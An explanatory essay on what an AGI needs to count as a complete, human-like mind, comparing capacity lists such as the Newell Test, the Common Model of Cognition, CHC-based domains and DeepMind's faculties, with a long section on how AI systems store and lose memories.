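# What an artificial general intelligence needs to count as a complete, human-like mind

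## What does it mean for an AI to be a complete mind, even a weak one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle the broad range of mental tasks that people handle. People usually contrast it with narrow systems, such as a program that only plays chess. Researchers have used the term since the early 2000s, and several large companies now name AGI as their goal, but there is still no agreement on what would count as reaching it. Much of the argument is about whether an AGI must perform as well as an ordinary adult, as well as an expert, or better than an expert. A less obvious disagreement is about what to measure.

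Which of these two hypothetical systems is the general intelligence? The first, the exam system, beats specialists on written tests in law, medicine and physics, but it starts every morning from the same state, with no memory of the day before, and never improves with practice. The second, the all-round system, remembers last week's conversations, picks up a new card game after a few rounds, talks sensibly, notices when a new problem has the same structure as an old one, and can work at something for an afternoon, but it does all of this worse than an average adult.

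The answer depends on whether someone is asking which capacities a system has or how strong each one is compared with a person's. A capacity is a general mental ability, such as remembering events or learning a skill, that serves many tasks. The exam system is extremely strong in some capacities but lacks others entirely, while the all-round system has every capacity on that short list but is weak in all of them.

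Children have general minds that are weaker than an adult's. A seven-year-old remembers a birthday party, learns the rules of a game, holds a conversation and sticks at a puzzle for a while. Most adults would do better at nearly all of this, but we don't consider the child's intelligence narrow, like a chess program's. The gap between children and adults also varies by ability. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that young children learn fast and flexibly but plan badly over the long term, and that the same rapid change in their minds explains both. She takes such trade-offs as a reason to deny that general intelligence exists in people or machines. That conclusion is too strong for the presence question, because answering it requires only a list of abilities and a way to check for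 each, not a single quantity called intelligence.

"Complete mind" here means a system that has every capacity on a stated list, however weak or strong each one is. The term is not established, and it has no meaning without such a list. Google DeepMind and a team led by Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety have each supplied one, according to Fortune (2026). Calling a system a "mind" here does not imply that it is conscious.

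Testing whether an AI has a mental faculty at all is harder than it sounds. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks to an AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then calculating what percentage of those adults the AI beats on each faculty. This works well for measuring how strong a faculty is, but it can't distinguish a very weak faculty from a missing one. A system that recalls yesterday slightly worse than every adult in the sample scores zero, and so does a system that recalls nothing. To tell them apart, a tester has to check whether the ability works at all on new material and whether it declines gradually as the task gets harder. Someone still has to decide how weak an ability can be before it no longer counts.

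### Models, weights, context windows and harnesses

Most current general-purpose AI systems have a language model at their core, and its design affects where to look for a capacity. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software splits the text into small pieces, usually words or parts of words. The network takes in the sequence so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the network again, building longer answers one piece at a time.

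The numbers inside the network are its weights. Training adjusts them, first to fit the model's predictions to a vast body of text, and then usually to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. The weights store what the model has learned about French grammar or organic chemistry. They usually stay fixed after training, however many conversations the model has.

Anything newer has to reach the model through its context window, the text and other input that it can take into account at one time. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that her sister is moving to Oslo. The model can use that information for the rest of the conversation because it is in the window. When she opens a new conversation on Tuesday, the window is empty and the weights have not changed, so the model has no record of the move. A skill that the model picks up from a few examples in the window is lost in the same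 way. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or in context, and they think a robust system should be able to keep what it learns.

Developers can work around some of this with a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, stored notes and repeated turns. A harness might save a note about Oslo on Monday and paste it into the model's context window on Tuesday. It might also feed the model's output back to it for hours so that the model can continue a long job.

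The model alone does not remember the sister, but the model plus its harness does, at least in the sense of producing the right answer. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because companies often don't disclose how it works, its parts may not separate cleanly, and it is what people use. They also point out that the human brain has modules too. They admit a drawback, which is that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on what someone built around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. This problem matters more when judging whether a capacity is present than when judging how strong it is, because a harness can appear to supply a capacity that is missing entirely. Anyone who claims that an AI "has memory" should specify whether they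 mean the model or the system.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace human intelligence in almost any part of industry or war. His examples include running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not resemble the brain, be conscious, or have any competence that their application doesn't strictly require. Gubrud's AGI could therefore lack a capacity entirely, as long as it could do the jobs of the workers and soldiers it replaced.

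Few people in AI noticed the paper, and the term was later proposed again separately. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. For a while the book's title combined both names. *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter by Voss (2002), lists the forthcoming book as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

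This second group defined AGI differently from Gubrud. The book described it, loosely, as AI with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems unknown to it at its creation. Voss wrote of the domain-independent skills that let a system learn anything. Neither description specifies how well the system must perform compared with a person. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, and he has proposed a formal definition that separates an intelligence's generality from its degree. This is close to the distinction between whether the parts of a mind are present and how strong they are, though by generality he means the range of problems a system can solve.

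Legg didn't define AGI at the time. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalls thinking of the term as the name of a field of study. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a kind of machine, so it needed a definition. By then, several definitions were in circulation.

### General without being human-level

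Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *General intelligence* that people should stop treating AGI and "human-level AI" as the same idea. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Humans also learn a far wider variety of subjects than chimpanzees do, including subjects they did not evolve to know, such as physics and skyscraper engineering. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever accounts for that difference.

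His contrast case is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was superhuman in one domain but not general. It could plan only over legal Go moves. It could never have planned to phone its opponent at night to disrupt his sleep, because it had no information about phones, sleep or people and no way to learn about them. A general system could learn about all three and connect them.

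An AI could be weaker than a human overall and still be highly general. It's natural to assume that broad learning ability comes with human-level performance, because humans are the only example of it. But evolution also gave humans many specialised adaptations, for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and a designer might leave some of these out. Yudkowsky expects that the resulting mind would look less like a disabled human than like something nobody has seen before.

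Yudkowsky argues only that this is possible, and he hedges accordingly. His argument shows that the two ideas are separable, but not that anyone can build the weaker mind or that it would stay weak for long. It also supports a slightly different claim, about generality rather than completeness. He judges generality by the breadth of what a system can learn, and his imagined mind is weaker partly because it lacks things that humans have. If a list of the capacities needed for a complete mind included outwitting other people, that mind could be general in his sense but incomplete by the list.

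*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that general intelligence is binary rather than a matter of degree, and that any system that has it is qualitatively more capable than every system that came before. If that's right, a weak all-round system wouldn't stay weak for long, because its generality would soon improve its abilities. Children are some evidence against the strong version of this view, since they are general for years while remaining much less capable than adults. But a defender of the view could fairly reply that children do grow up.

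### Legg's minimal AGI

Legg now defines "minimal AGI", the lowest of his levels, as an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Full AGI, the next level, covers everything human cognition can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond that, but he says every definition of it he has tried has had serious problems. In the Google DeepMind interview of December 2025, he said that AI had not yet reached the minimal level and guessed that it would in about two years. The systems of the time spoke some 150 languages but were poor at learning a skill over an extended period and at reasoning about a scene, such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away.

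Legg's proposed test requires an AI to do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" as well as a typical person does them, although the phrase alone could mean only that the AI can do them to some degree. He would assemble thousands of tasks with known typical human performance, and a system that fell short on any of them would fail. If it passed, a team of people would have a month or two, and permission to look inside the system, to search for a cognitive thing that people can typically do and it can't. The system would fail if they found even one. "Minimal" on Legg's scale therefore means at the level of a typical person.

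Some critics think even this standard is too low. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to a version from Legg that required better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can typically do. Marcus replied that people are bad at multi-digit arithmetic, and that nobody would buy a calculator just because it beat the average person. He wants an artificial general intelligence to be flexible, resourceful and at least as reliable as humans.

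Legg argues against a higher bar on the grounds that many people would fail it, and we believe that people have general intelligence. This is a good argument, but it also counts against his own bar. A typical seven-year-old would fail a battery of tasks set at typical adult performance, and most of us believe that seven-year-olds have general intelligence too. Legg could answer that he wants to mark a moment in history, when machines come to belong in roughly the same category as ourselves, and an adult standard is a sensible choice for that. But both imagined systems get the same result on his test. Neither counts as a minimal AGI, the exam system because it can't remember yesterday or learn from practice, and the all-round system because it does everything a bit badly.

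## Which capacities have researchers put on the list?

Legg's test would start with thousands of tasks and end with a team of people looking for gaps. To call a mind complete, a tester needs a list of capacities short enough to work through to the end. Psychologists and computer scientists have written such lists since at least 1980, but the lists differ, mostly because their writers had different purposes.

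### Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, thought that psychologists had neglected the mind as a whole. They built careful theories of single abilities, such as short-term memory, but rarely asked whether a person with the memory they described could function. A theory that predicted exactly which words people forget from a list would still be wrong if it implied that nobody can follow a story. In 1980, and again in 1990, Newell listed 13 things that a theory of the whole mind would have to explain.

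In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, of Carnegie Mellon University, condensed Allen Newell's criteria to twelve and called the result the Newell Test. Nine concern what a mind does: it behaves flexibly, works in real time, acts in ways that serve its needs, draws on vast knowledge, copes with surprises and its own errors, combines different pieces of knowledge, uses language, has some awareness of itself, and learns. The other three require that a mind can develop in a growing child, arise through evolution, and run on a brain. These three matter for a theory of human beings, but an AI could fail all of them without lacking any capacity.

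Newell thought flexibility was the most important capacity. Formally, he meant computational universality, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. People fall short because they forget and make slips, so the test requires a theory to explain both the universality and the failures. Informally, flexibility means that people can learn skills evolution can't have prepared them for, such as air-traffic control and computer programming.

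Anderson and Lebiere suggested a way to grade each criterion. For combining knowledge, they wanted a single system to produce inference, induction, metaphor and analogy without being set up for any of them, because a programmer can always rig a system to produce one clever inference. For language, they proposed having the system read a passage and answer questions about it. For learning, they wanted several kinds, including learning facts, remembering events and acquiring skills.

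They then evaluated two theories: ACT-R, their own computer model of human thinking, and classical connectionism, a family of relatively simple neural-network models. They had planned to give letter grades, but grading their own theory against a rival seemed improper, so they ranked the twelve criteria within each theory from best met to worst met. ACT-R did best on real-time performance, connectionism did best on its relation to the brain, and both did worst on evolution. The rankings show where each theory needs work, but not which is closer to covering a whole mind, and they set no pass mark.

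Niels Taatgen, in *Poppering the Newell test* (2003), objected that the test gives theories too much credit for the areas they cover, when it should try to exclude false predictions. I think he's right about theories of human beings, which should predict our mistakes as well as our successes. ACT-R can't remember a long string of digits presented at one per second, and its developers count this as a success because most people can't either. The same limit wouldn't count as a success in an AI. Someone asking whether an AI is complete wants to know about coverage, which Taatgen thought was the wrong thing to stress.

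An earlier proposal comes even closer to the idea of a complete but weak mind. In 1992 the AI researcher Steven Vere suggested a "Cognitive Decathlon", in which AI systems would compete on their cumulative score across many events testing mental abilities. Like a human decathlete, a contestant would compete only against other all-rounders, so it wouldn't need to beat the specialists at any single event.

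### The Common Model of Cognition

ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a theory of the mind's fixed machinery that is precise enough to run as a program. Newell helped create another, Soar. John Laird leads work on Soar, and Paul Rosenbloom had moved from Soar to his own architecture, Sigma, when the two of them and Lebiere wrote down in 2017 what their three architectures had in common. They called the result a standard model of the mind, by analogy with the standard model in particle physics. It was later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. Brain Inspired, a podcast on neuroscience and AI, describes its purpose as building consensus on "the minimal components for a human-like mind".

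The model has five main parts: perception, motor control, working memory, declarative long-term memory and procedural long-term memory. Declarative memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds knowledge of what to do in different situations. Working memory holds what the mind is currently dealing with, and the other parts exchange most of their information through it.

Suppose a driver sees a traffic light turn amber. Perception puts this into working memory. Procedural memory compares the contents of working memory with all the skills it stores and selects one action, which might be to recall how long this light stays amber. Declarative memory supplies the answer, which goes into working memory. On the next cycle, procedural memory selects another action, to brake, and motor control carries it out. In a person, each cycle takes about a twentieth of a second. Both long-term memories, procedural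 and declarative, learn as the system runs.

This list has no part for planning, language or understanding other people. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom think these abilities come from the five parts running cycle after cycle on the right knowledge. A system could therefore have every part and still be unable to hold a conversation because it had never learned a language. A baby might count as complete on this list, or nearly so. The list helps someone building a mind decide what to put in and what to let the system learn, but it is less useful for finding out whether a finished AI can talk.

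The evidence for the model is that separate research programmes converged on it. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord question whether the standard of evidence for that convergence is high enough, though they allow that the problem may be fixable. There is some reason to worry, because Laird and Rosenbloom both worked on Soar with Newell, and Lebiere co-wrote the Newell Test, so the three architectures are not independent evidence for the model.

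Thomas Hinrichs and Kenneth Forbus, in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017), accept that the field needs a unifying framework but doubt the comparison with physics. Physicists have symmetry laws that make their standard model predictive, while psychologists have nothing similar for determining which parts a mind must have. Researchers may not agree on which elements to include and have no conventional level of detail for listing them, problems that every later list has shared. One researcher might list "memory" as a single element, for example, while another lists five kinds of memory.

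### Ten domains from a century of mental tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It takes its list of those abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model that psychologists derived from the statistics of ability tests. The theory rests on more than a century of test data, and by the 2000s it had shaped almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-on-one. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose work on CHC the paper relies on, is a co-author.

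CHC theory is based on a statistical method called factor analysis. For example, a psychologist might give several hundred people three verbal tests (vocabulary, reading and general knowledge) and three spatial tests (jigsaws, maps and mentally rotating shapes). The psychologist then calculates a correlation for every pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If the correlations are about 0.6 between tests of the same kind and about 0.2 between a verbal test and a spatial one, one simple explanation is that the six tests draw on two weakly related underlying abilities.

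In factor analysis, those unobserved abilities are the factors. In the simplest case, with one factor and with scores put on a common scale, a person's score on test *i* is

score on test *i* = *λᵢF* + *eᵢ*

where *F* is the person's level on the factor, *λᵢ* (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and *eᵢ* is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a reading test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A computer searches for the loadings that bring the predicted correlations as close as possible to the real ones. If the fit is poor, the psychologist adds another factor and tries again.

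A psychologist names each factor by looking at which tests load heavily on it and deciding what they have in common. Factors also correlate with one another, so psychologists can repeat the analysis on the factors themselves. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of several hundred sets of test data and arranged the results in three levels: many narrow abilities, a handful of broad ones, and one general factor at the top. CHC theory merges his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn.

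Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad level into ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems without relying only on learned habits
- working memory
- long-term memory storage, which means learning new information and keeping it
- long-term memory retrieval, which means getting at stored knowledge quickly and accurately, without making things up
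- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10 percent of an overall AGI score and contains several narrower abilities. Storage, for example, includes remembering the gist of a story, carrying out a procedure when given its name, recalling a particular event with its time and place, and following a user's stated preferences without reminders.

The list is a set of human factors that the team edited for use on machines. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, rather than deriving them from factor analysis. Some entries, such as the quality of an AI's synthesised voice, can't have come from human test scores. The team also left out movement and touch on purpose, because they wanted to measure a mind and not its sensors and limbs.

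They test narrow abilities because a system can sometimes do well on a broad task through what they call compensatory strategies, using an ability it has in place of one it lacks. A student with a poor memory and excellent notes, for example, may do well in an open-book exam. Testing each ability separately makes such gaps easier to detect, and so helps show whether a system is complete.

Factor analysis is likely to miss abilities that everyone shares, though, because it works on differences between people. Almost every healthy adult can remember whether they ate breakfast today, so a test of this would give nearly everyone the same score. Scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so no factor would appear. Yet an AI may well lack such an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the human factors only as headings and putting many easy items under them,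 including some that almost any adult would pass.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues also list ten capacities, but they drew on a wider range of evidence: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can show that two abilities are separate even when healthy people have both. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed words about as well as anyone else, despite having trouble remembering the training. Learning a skill and remembering facts or events must therefore depend on at least partly different processes. Accordingly, DeepMind's list has separate entries for procedural memory and episodic memory (memory of particular events).

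Eight of the ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, holding on to a goal and suppressing habits

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several faculties. For example, a person negotiating a pay rise has to read faces, remember what the company said last year, plan, and choose words. DeepMind's researchers wanted to know both whether a system has each faculty and whether it can combine them.

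The DeepMind taxonomy describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does it, following the vision scientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between what a system computes and the mechanism that computes it. A model that remembers last week by searching a text file and one that remembers it by changing its weights get the same credit if they remember equally well. This is the natural choice for comparing systems as different as a brain and a language model. It also explains why the taxonomy treats working memory as one of several executive functions, while the Common Model puts it at the center of the whole system. In the taxonomy, manipulating information for a purpose combines memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

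The rule of defining a capacity by what a system does, not how it does it, is hard to follow completely. Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles or making inferences, and they add that automatic pattern matching typically wouldn't count. That definition is partly about mechanism, because a system could reach the same correct conclusion either way. A tester could still try to separate reasoning from pattern matching through behaviour, for example by using problems unlike anything in the training data. Burnell and colleagues also list "thought generation", the production of internal thoughts, and admit that it may be impossible to evaluate.

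Learning and memory are also difficult to separate, but the researchers do it quite well by defining learning as acquiring something and memory as keeping it. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in new ones has a learning failure. If it takes in a new fact but loses it a week later, the failure is in memory. The list also includes abilities that a quick definition of memory would miss, such as remembering to buy milk when you reach the shop and forgetting outdated information.

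Speed is one of the ten domains in the CHC-based list, but Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty. They would measure it across all the faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. I think this is the better approach for judging whether a mind is complete. A system that needs an hour to recall your name still remembers it, so speed seems closer to a measure of how strong a capacity is than to a capacity itself.

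They don't claim the list is definitive. They expect that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities no human has. They hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any one of the ten would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they say research has yet to demonstrate this.

### One agent that can learn anything

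Seth Herd, who has spent more than two decades studying how the brain performs complex thinking, proposed a much shorter list. In *Real AGI*, a post from about 2024, he defines AGI as "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". Reasoning means thinking longer to get a better answer, and reflection means thinking about one's own thinking. An entity is a whole mind, rather than a tool or part of a mind. Autonomy means acting without close direction, including working out new subgoals. The entity must also keep learning from experience after its original training.

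Herd also likes the name "parahuman AGI" for a system that has all the cognitive capacities humans have and works alongside them. He describes AI without these capacities as "cognitively incomplete" and thinks it is wishful to hope it will stay that way.

Herd argues that several capacities follow from full generality. People can think about anything "with some success", including their own thoughts. This reflection lets them arrange many steps of thought into deliberate reasoning. They can also think about topics they have never met before, which requires learning, and they have to find new information, which he says almost requires autonomy. "With some success" is a low bar, so his idea suits a mind that is complete but weak.

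The step to autonomy is the weakest. A system might be able to think about anything while someone else chose its goals and brought it information. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and acting without close direction seems to involve both. A very capable assistant that always waits for instructions may be able to act on its own but lack the habit or permission to do so.

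Herd counts at least four kinds of continuous learning in people: working memory, the gradual learning of facts and habits, episodic memory, and learning from reward. When he wrote the article, he thought agents built on language models had "one and a fraction" of the four. Their context window served as working memory, and a crude search through stored text stood in for episodic memory. But calling working memory a kind of learning stretches the word. Herd himself says, in a draft he posted underneath the article, that adding material to the context "isn't quite learning".

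Herd thought the missing capacities would be relatively easy to add to a language model, because the model could largely run the other components. A commenter replied that agency is more than predicting sequences with a few hacks added. Even if Herd's list is right, it doesn't settle that dispute.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, gives a similar definition but lists hardly any capacities. He pictures AGI as one design that can learn to do any job by itself, just as people with the same basic kind of brain became surgeons, pilots and company directors. Engineers wouldn't need to build a separate version for every occupation. *Real AGI* calls the two definitions highly similar, though Byrnes doesn't specify all the same abilities.

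His picture is close to Newell's idea of flexibility and Yudkowsky's idea of generality. It is based almost entirely on one capacity, learning, and requires a lot of it. The weak all-round system described at the beginning, which can pick up a card game in a few rounds, has some of this capacity but might never learn to be a surgeon.

### Where the lists disagree

That all-round system had five capacities: memory, analogy, conversation, learning and extended reasoning. None of the lists contains exactly these five. The table omits Byrnes's picture because it would fill only the learning row.

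| Capacity | Newell Test | Common Model | Ten CHC-based domains | DeepMind faculties | Herd's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Split between "vast knowledge base" and the kinds of learning | Three of the five main parts | Working memory, storage and retrieval, each a domain | A basic faculty, with working memory under executive functions | Under learning |
| Analogy | An example of combining knowledge | No separate part | No entry by that name; induction is closest | Analogical reasoning, under reasoning | Not listed |
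| Conversation | Under natural language, though the proposed test is reading | No separate part | "Natural conversation", a voice skill under auditory processing | Spread over perception, generation and social cognition | Not listed |
| Learning | A criterion | A process in both long-term memories | Mainly long-term memory storage | A basic faculty | A defining property |
| Extended reasoning | No criterion; flexible behaviour is closest | Many cycles in sequence | Planning, under on-the-spot reasoning | Planning, goal maintenance and sustained attention | Reasoning, with autonomy |

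The lists differ because the researchers were asking different questions, as their treatment of analogy shows. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom asked what machinery a mind needs. Analogy is something that machinery can do, so they didn't list it as a separate part. CHC theorists asked how people's test scores vary together. People who are good at analogy puzzles tend to be good at other puzzles about finding a rule, so the statistics give little reason to separate the two skills. Burnell and colleagues asked what a generally intelligent system should be able to do, which clearly includes using one situation to draw conclusions about another. All three lists could be right, because leaving analogy off a list of parts doesn't imply that a mind can do without it.

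Memory fills three of ten places on the CHC-based list and one of ten on DeepMind's. This doesn't mean that one team thinks memory is three times as important, but it does affect the result when someone counts a system's capacities or adds up its scores, because a single underlying fault may count against the system on one item or several. A system that couldn't retain anything new would fail at storage on the first list, and at both learning and memory on the second.

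The lists also differ in substance. Self-knowledge is one of Newell's criteria, a basic faculty for DeepMind and a defining property for Herd, but it has no domain of its own on the CHC-based list. A system could score 100 percent on that list without being tested directly on whether it can tell how well it is learning. The same list has detailed entries for rhythm and musical judgment, though it's hard to believe that someone who can't keep a beat has an incomplete mind. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, say that a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently.

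Conversation may be the most familiar sign of a mind, but it isn't a top-level item on any of the lists. On the CHC-based list, "natural conversation" means keeping a spoken exchange fluid, without long delays or too many interruptions. Understanding what the other person thinks comes under on-the-spot reasoning, as theory of mind, and understanding written language comes under reading. A system could therefore pass every relevant item and still be tiresome to talk to, because passing them separately doesn't show that it can do them all at once. DeepMind's composite faculties are an attempt to solve this problem.

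A list of behaviours is the best starting point for judging whether an AI has a capacity, because an engineer can build a system with none of the Common Model's divisions, and test factors can miss capacities everyone shares. A list of parts is more useful afterwards, for explaining why a system failed. A model might lose track of a long argument because it never stored an earlier step, couldn't find the step again, or had it available but chose the wrong thing to do next. These failures would look much the same but need different repairs.

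## What must it be able to remember?

Every list includes some form of memory. Psychologists distinguish at least five kinds, and a person can lose one and keep the rest.

Suppose a woman's sister is moving to Oslo. Working memory holds information while she uses it, such as the prices of two flights and a hotel as she adds them up in her head. Semantic memory stores general knowledge that isn't tied to any event, such as the fact that Oslo is in Norway. Episodic memory stores particular events with their time and place, such as the lunch at which her sister broke the news. Procedural memory stores skills, such as how to drive the removal van. Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as ringing her sister on the day of the move, which she could forget to do even if she knew the date.

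### Where an AI system keeps things

Engineers didn't design current AI systems around these five kinds of memory. A typical system stores information in up to four places, and some of these serve as more than one kind.

During a conversation, a model's context window serves as working memory and holds every word exactly as the user typed it. People need episodic memory to recall what someone said an hour ago, because nobody keeps a sentence in mind that long without repeating it, but the model still has the sentence in its window. The window has a limited size, though, and its contents don't carry over to a new conversation. A model also doesn't always make good use of everything in the window. In notes posted under *Real AGI*, Herd suggests that human working memory has a similar problem, in that a lot fits in but is hard to get out usefully.

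When a conversation outgrows the window, a harness can ask the model to summarise the older part and replace it with the summary. The summary might record that the user's sister is moving to Norway in the spring but leave out the city, the name of her new employer, and anything else that didn't seem important at the time. The model can't check the summary for mistakes because it no longer has the original, and after several rounds it is working from summaries of summaries.

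A searchable store keeps the original text outside the window. In one common design, software cuts old conversations into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the window. The store can keep everything, but the model can't use a passage that the search misses. If the user asks what to pack for a visit to her sister, the search may not turn up the message about Oslo. The search can also return an old plan without the later message that cancelled it.

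A model's weights serve as its semantic memory and much of its procedural memory, such as how to write a formal letter. They keep little record of where this knowledge came from, but people also forget where they learned most facts. The more serious limitation is that the weights store nothing new during ordinary use.

None of these places provides prospective memory. A language model does nothing between calls, so it can't detect that moving day has arrived. The harness has to start the model using a clock or a schedule, and the model then has to connect the current time with what it intended to do.

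### Henry Molaison

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old whose epilepsy was so severe that he couldn't work. Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, including most of the amygdala and the front part of the hippocampus. The seizures became less frequent, but Molaison could no longer retain new events. He reread magazines without finding them familiar, and he didn't recognize researchers who had worked with him for years. He had also lost some memories from before the operation. Scientists referred to him as H.M. until he died in 2008.

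He still talked fluently, scored above average on an intelligence test, and could repeat a short string of digits. He once remembered the number 584 for 15 minutes by going over a scheme he had invented for it. A minute or so after he stopped, he had forgotten the number, the scheme, and that anyone had asked him to remember something.

The psychologist Brenda Milner found that Molaison could still learn a skill. In a study she published in 1962, he traced the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. Almost everyone is bad at this at first because the hand seems to move the wrong way. Over three successive days of practice, his errors fell and he kept the improvement overnight, yet each day he did not remember having done the task before. The patients who later learned to read mirror-reversed words also kept the skill without remembering the practice.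 Molaison also picked up a little general knowledge, since he could draw the floor plan of a house he moved into five years after the operation.

AI researchers often borrow the language of such cases. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, say current models have a kind of "amnesia" that resets them with every new session. Unlike Molaison, a model can go back to something from hours earlier in the same session. But without a memory store, it retains less than he did once the session ends, because it also loses any new skill.

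Molaison plainly had a mind, so the ability to form lasting memories of events can't be necessary for having one. But he had built that mind over 27 years with a working hippocampus, so his case doesn't show whether a mind can develop without that ability. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three young people who had suffered damage to the hippocampus early in life, in one case at birth. They remembered everyday events too poorly to give a reliable account of their day, but they went to ordinary schools, and their language and factual knowledge were in the low average to average range. Their cases suggest that a mind can develop with very little episodic memory, though they don't prove that one could develop with none.

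Lasting episodic memory therefore looks typical of a mind but not necessary for one. A complete mind does need it by Hendrycks's and DeepMind's lists, which both include episodic memory, so by those lists Molaison's mind was incomplete after 1953. His injury doesn't imply that his intelligence had become narrow. But because of it, he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life, and an AI with the same gap would need someone to keep reminding it what it was doing.

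### Why GPT-5 scored zero

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests of long-term memory storage to rule out help from the context window. The AI encounters something new, has 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and then answers questions in a new session with external tools switched off. It might meet several fictional people and later have to say which one is the botanist. It might read a 3,000-word story and later explain the characters' motives, or see 10 to 20 words and later reproduce the set with few words missing or added. Some items test whether the memory affects behaviour without a reminder. A user might mention once that she likes the Oxford comma, and a week later the tester checks whether the AI uses it in its writing.

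Hendrycks and colleagues measure the delay in experience rather than hours. This makes sense for a machine because people forget over two days partly because so much else happens, while an untouched context window doesn't change. The new session matters because two days of non-stop talk, at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day, is only 288,000 words. The largest context windows can hold that much text, so a model could otherwise pass by rereading it.

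GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for working memory. It got full marks for text, and most of the points it lost were for sound and images. It scored zero for storage, as GPT-4 had. That zero follows almost directly from the model's design and the test's rules, because with fixed weights, an empty context window and no tools, the model had nowhere to store anything.

It is also unclear whether the rule on external tools covers a product's own saved notes, because the example Hendrycks and colleagues give is internet search. Such notes already existed in 2024, when Herd observed that GPT-4o was guessing which information was important and saving it. He thought the feature fairly useful. The zero is best read as a score for the model, not for every product built on it.

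### Tests from 2025 and 2026

As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other researchers have tested newer systems under different rules. *When Does Memory Help?*, a 2026 paper on agents with long-term memory, distinguishes tests in which a model reads a long context it is given from tests in which a system has to write things down and find them later. Only the second kind of test requires something like memory across sessions.

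Models now do well on simple tests of reading. *TriggerBench* (2026) reports near-perfect recall from contexts of 100,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) uses harder material, a 200-chapter narrative of about 103,000 tokens, with 686 questions on who did what, where and when. The same characters appear repeatedly, so a system has to tell similar events apart, much as you might have to work out at which of several lunches your sister mentioned Oslo.

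*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested writing and finding in memory on a far larger scale. It used records of AI agents carrying out tasks on customised websites, including a shop and a workplace service system, and 451 questions that a colleague experienced with those sites could answer. Each memory system takes in the records of up to about 500 tasks (some 115 million tokens), one after another. It then receives a question and returns a limited amount of evidence, from which a separate model writes the answer.

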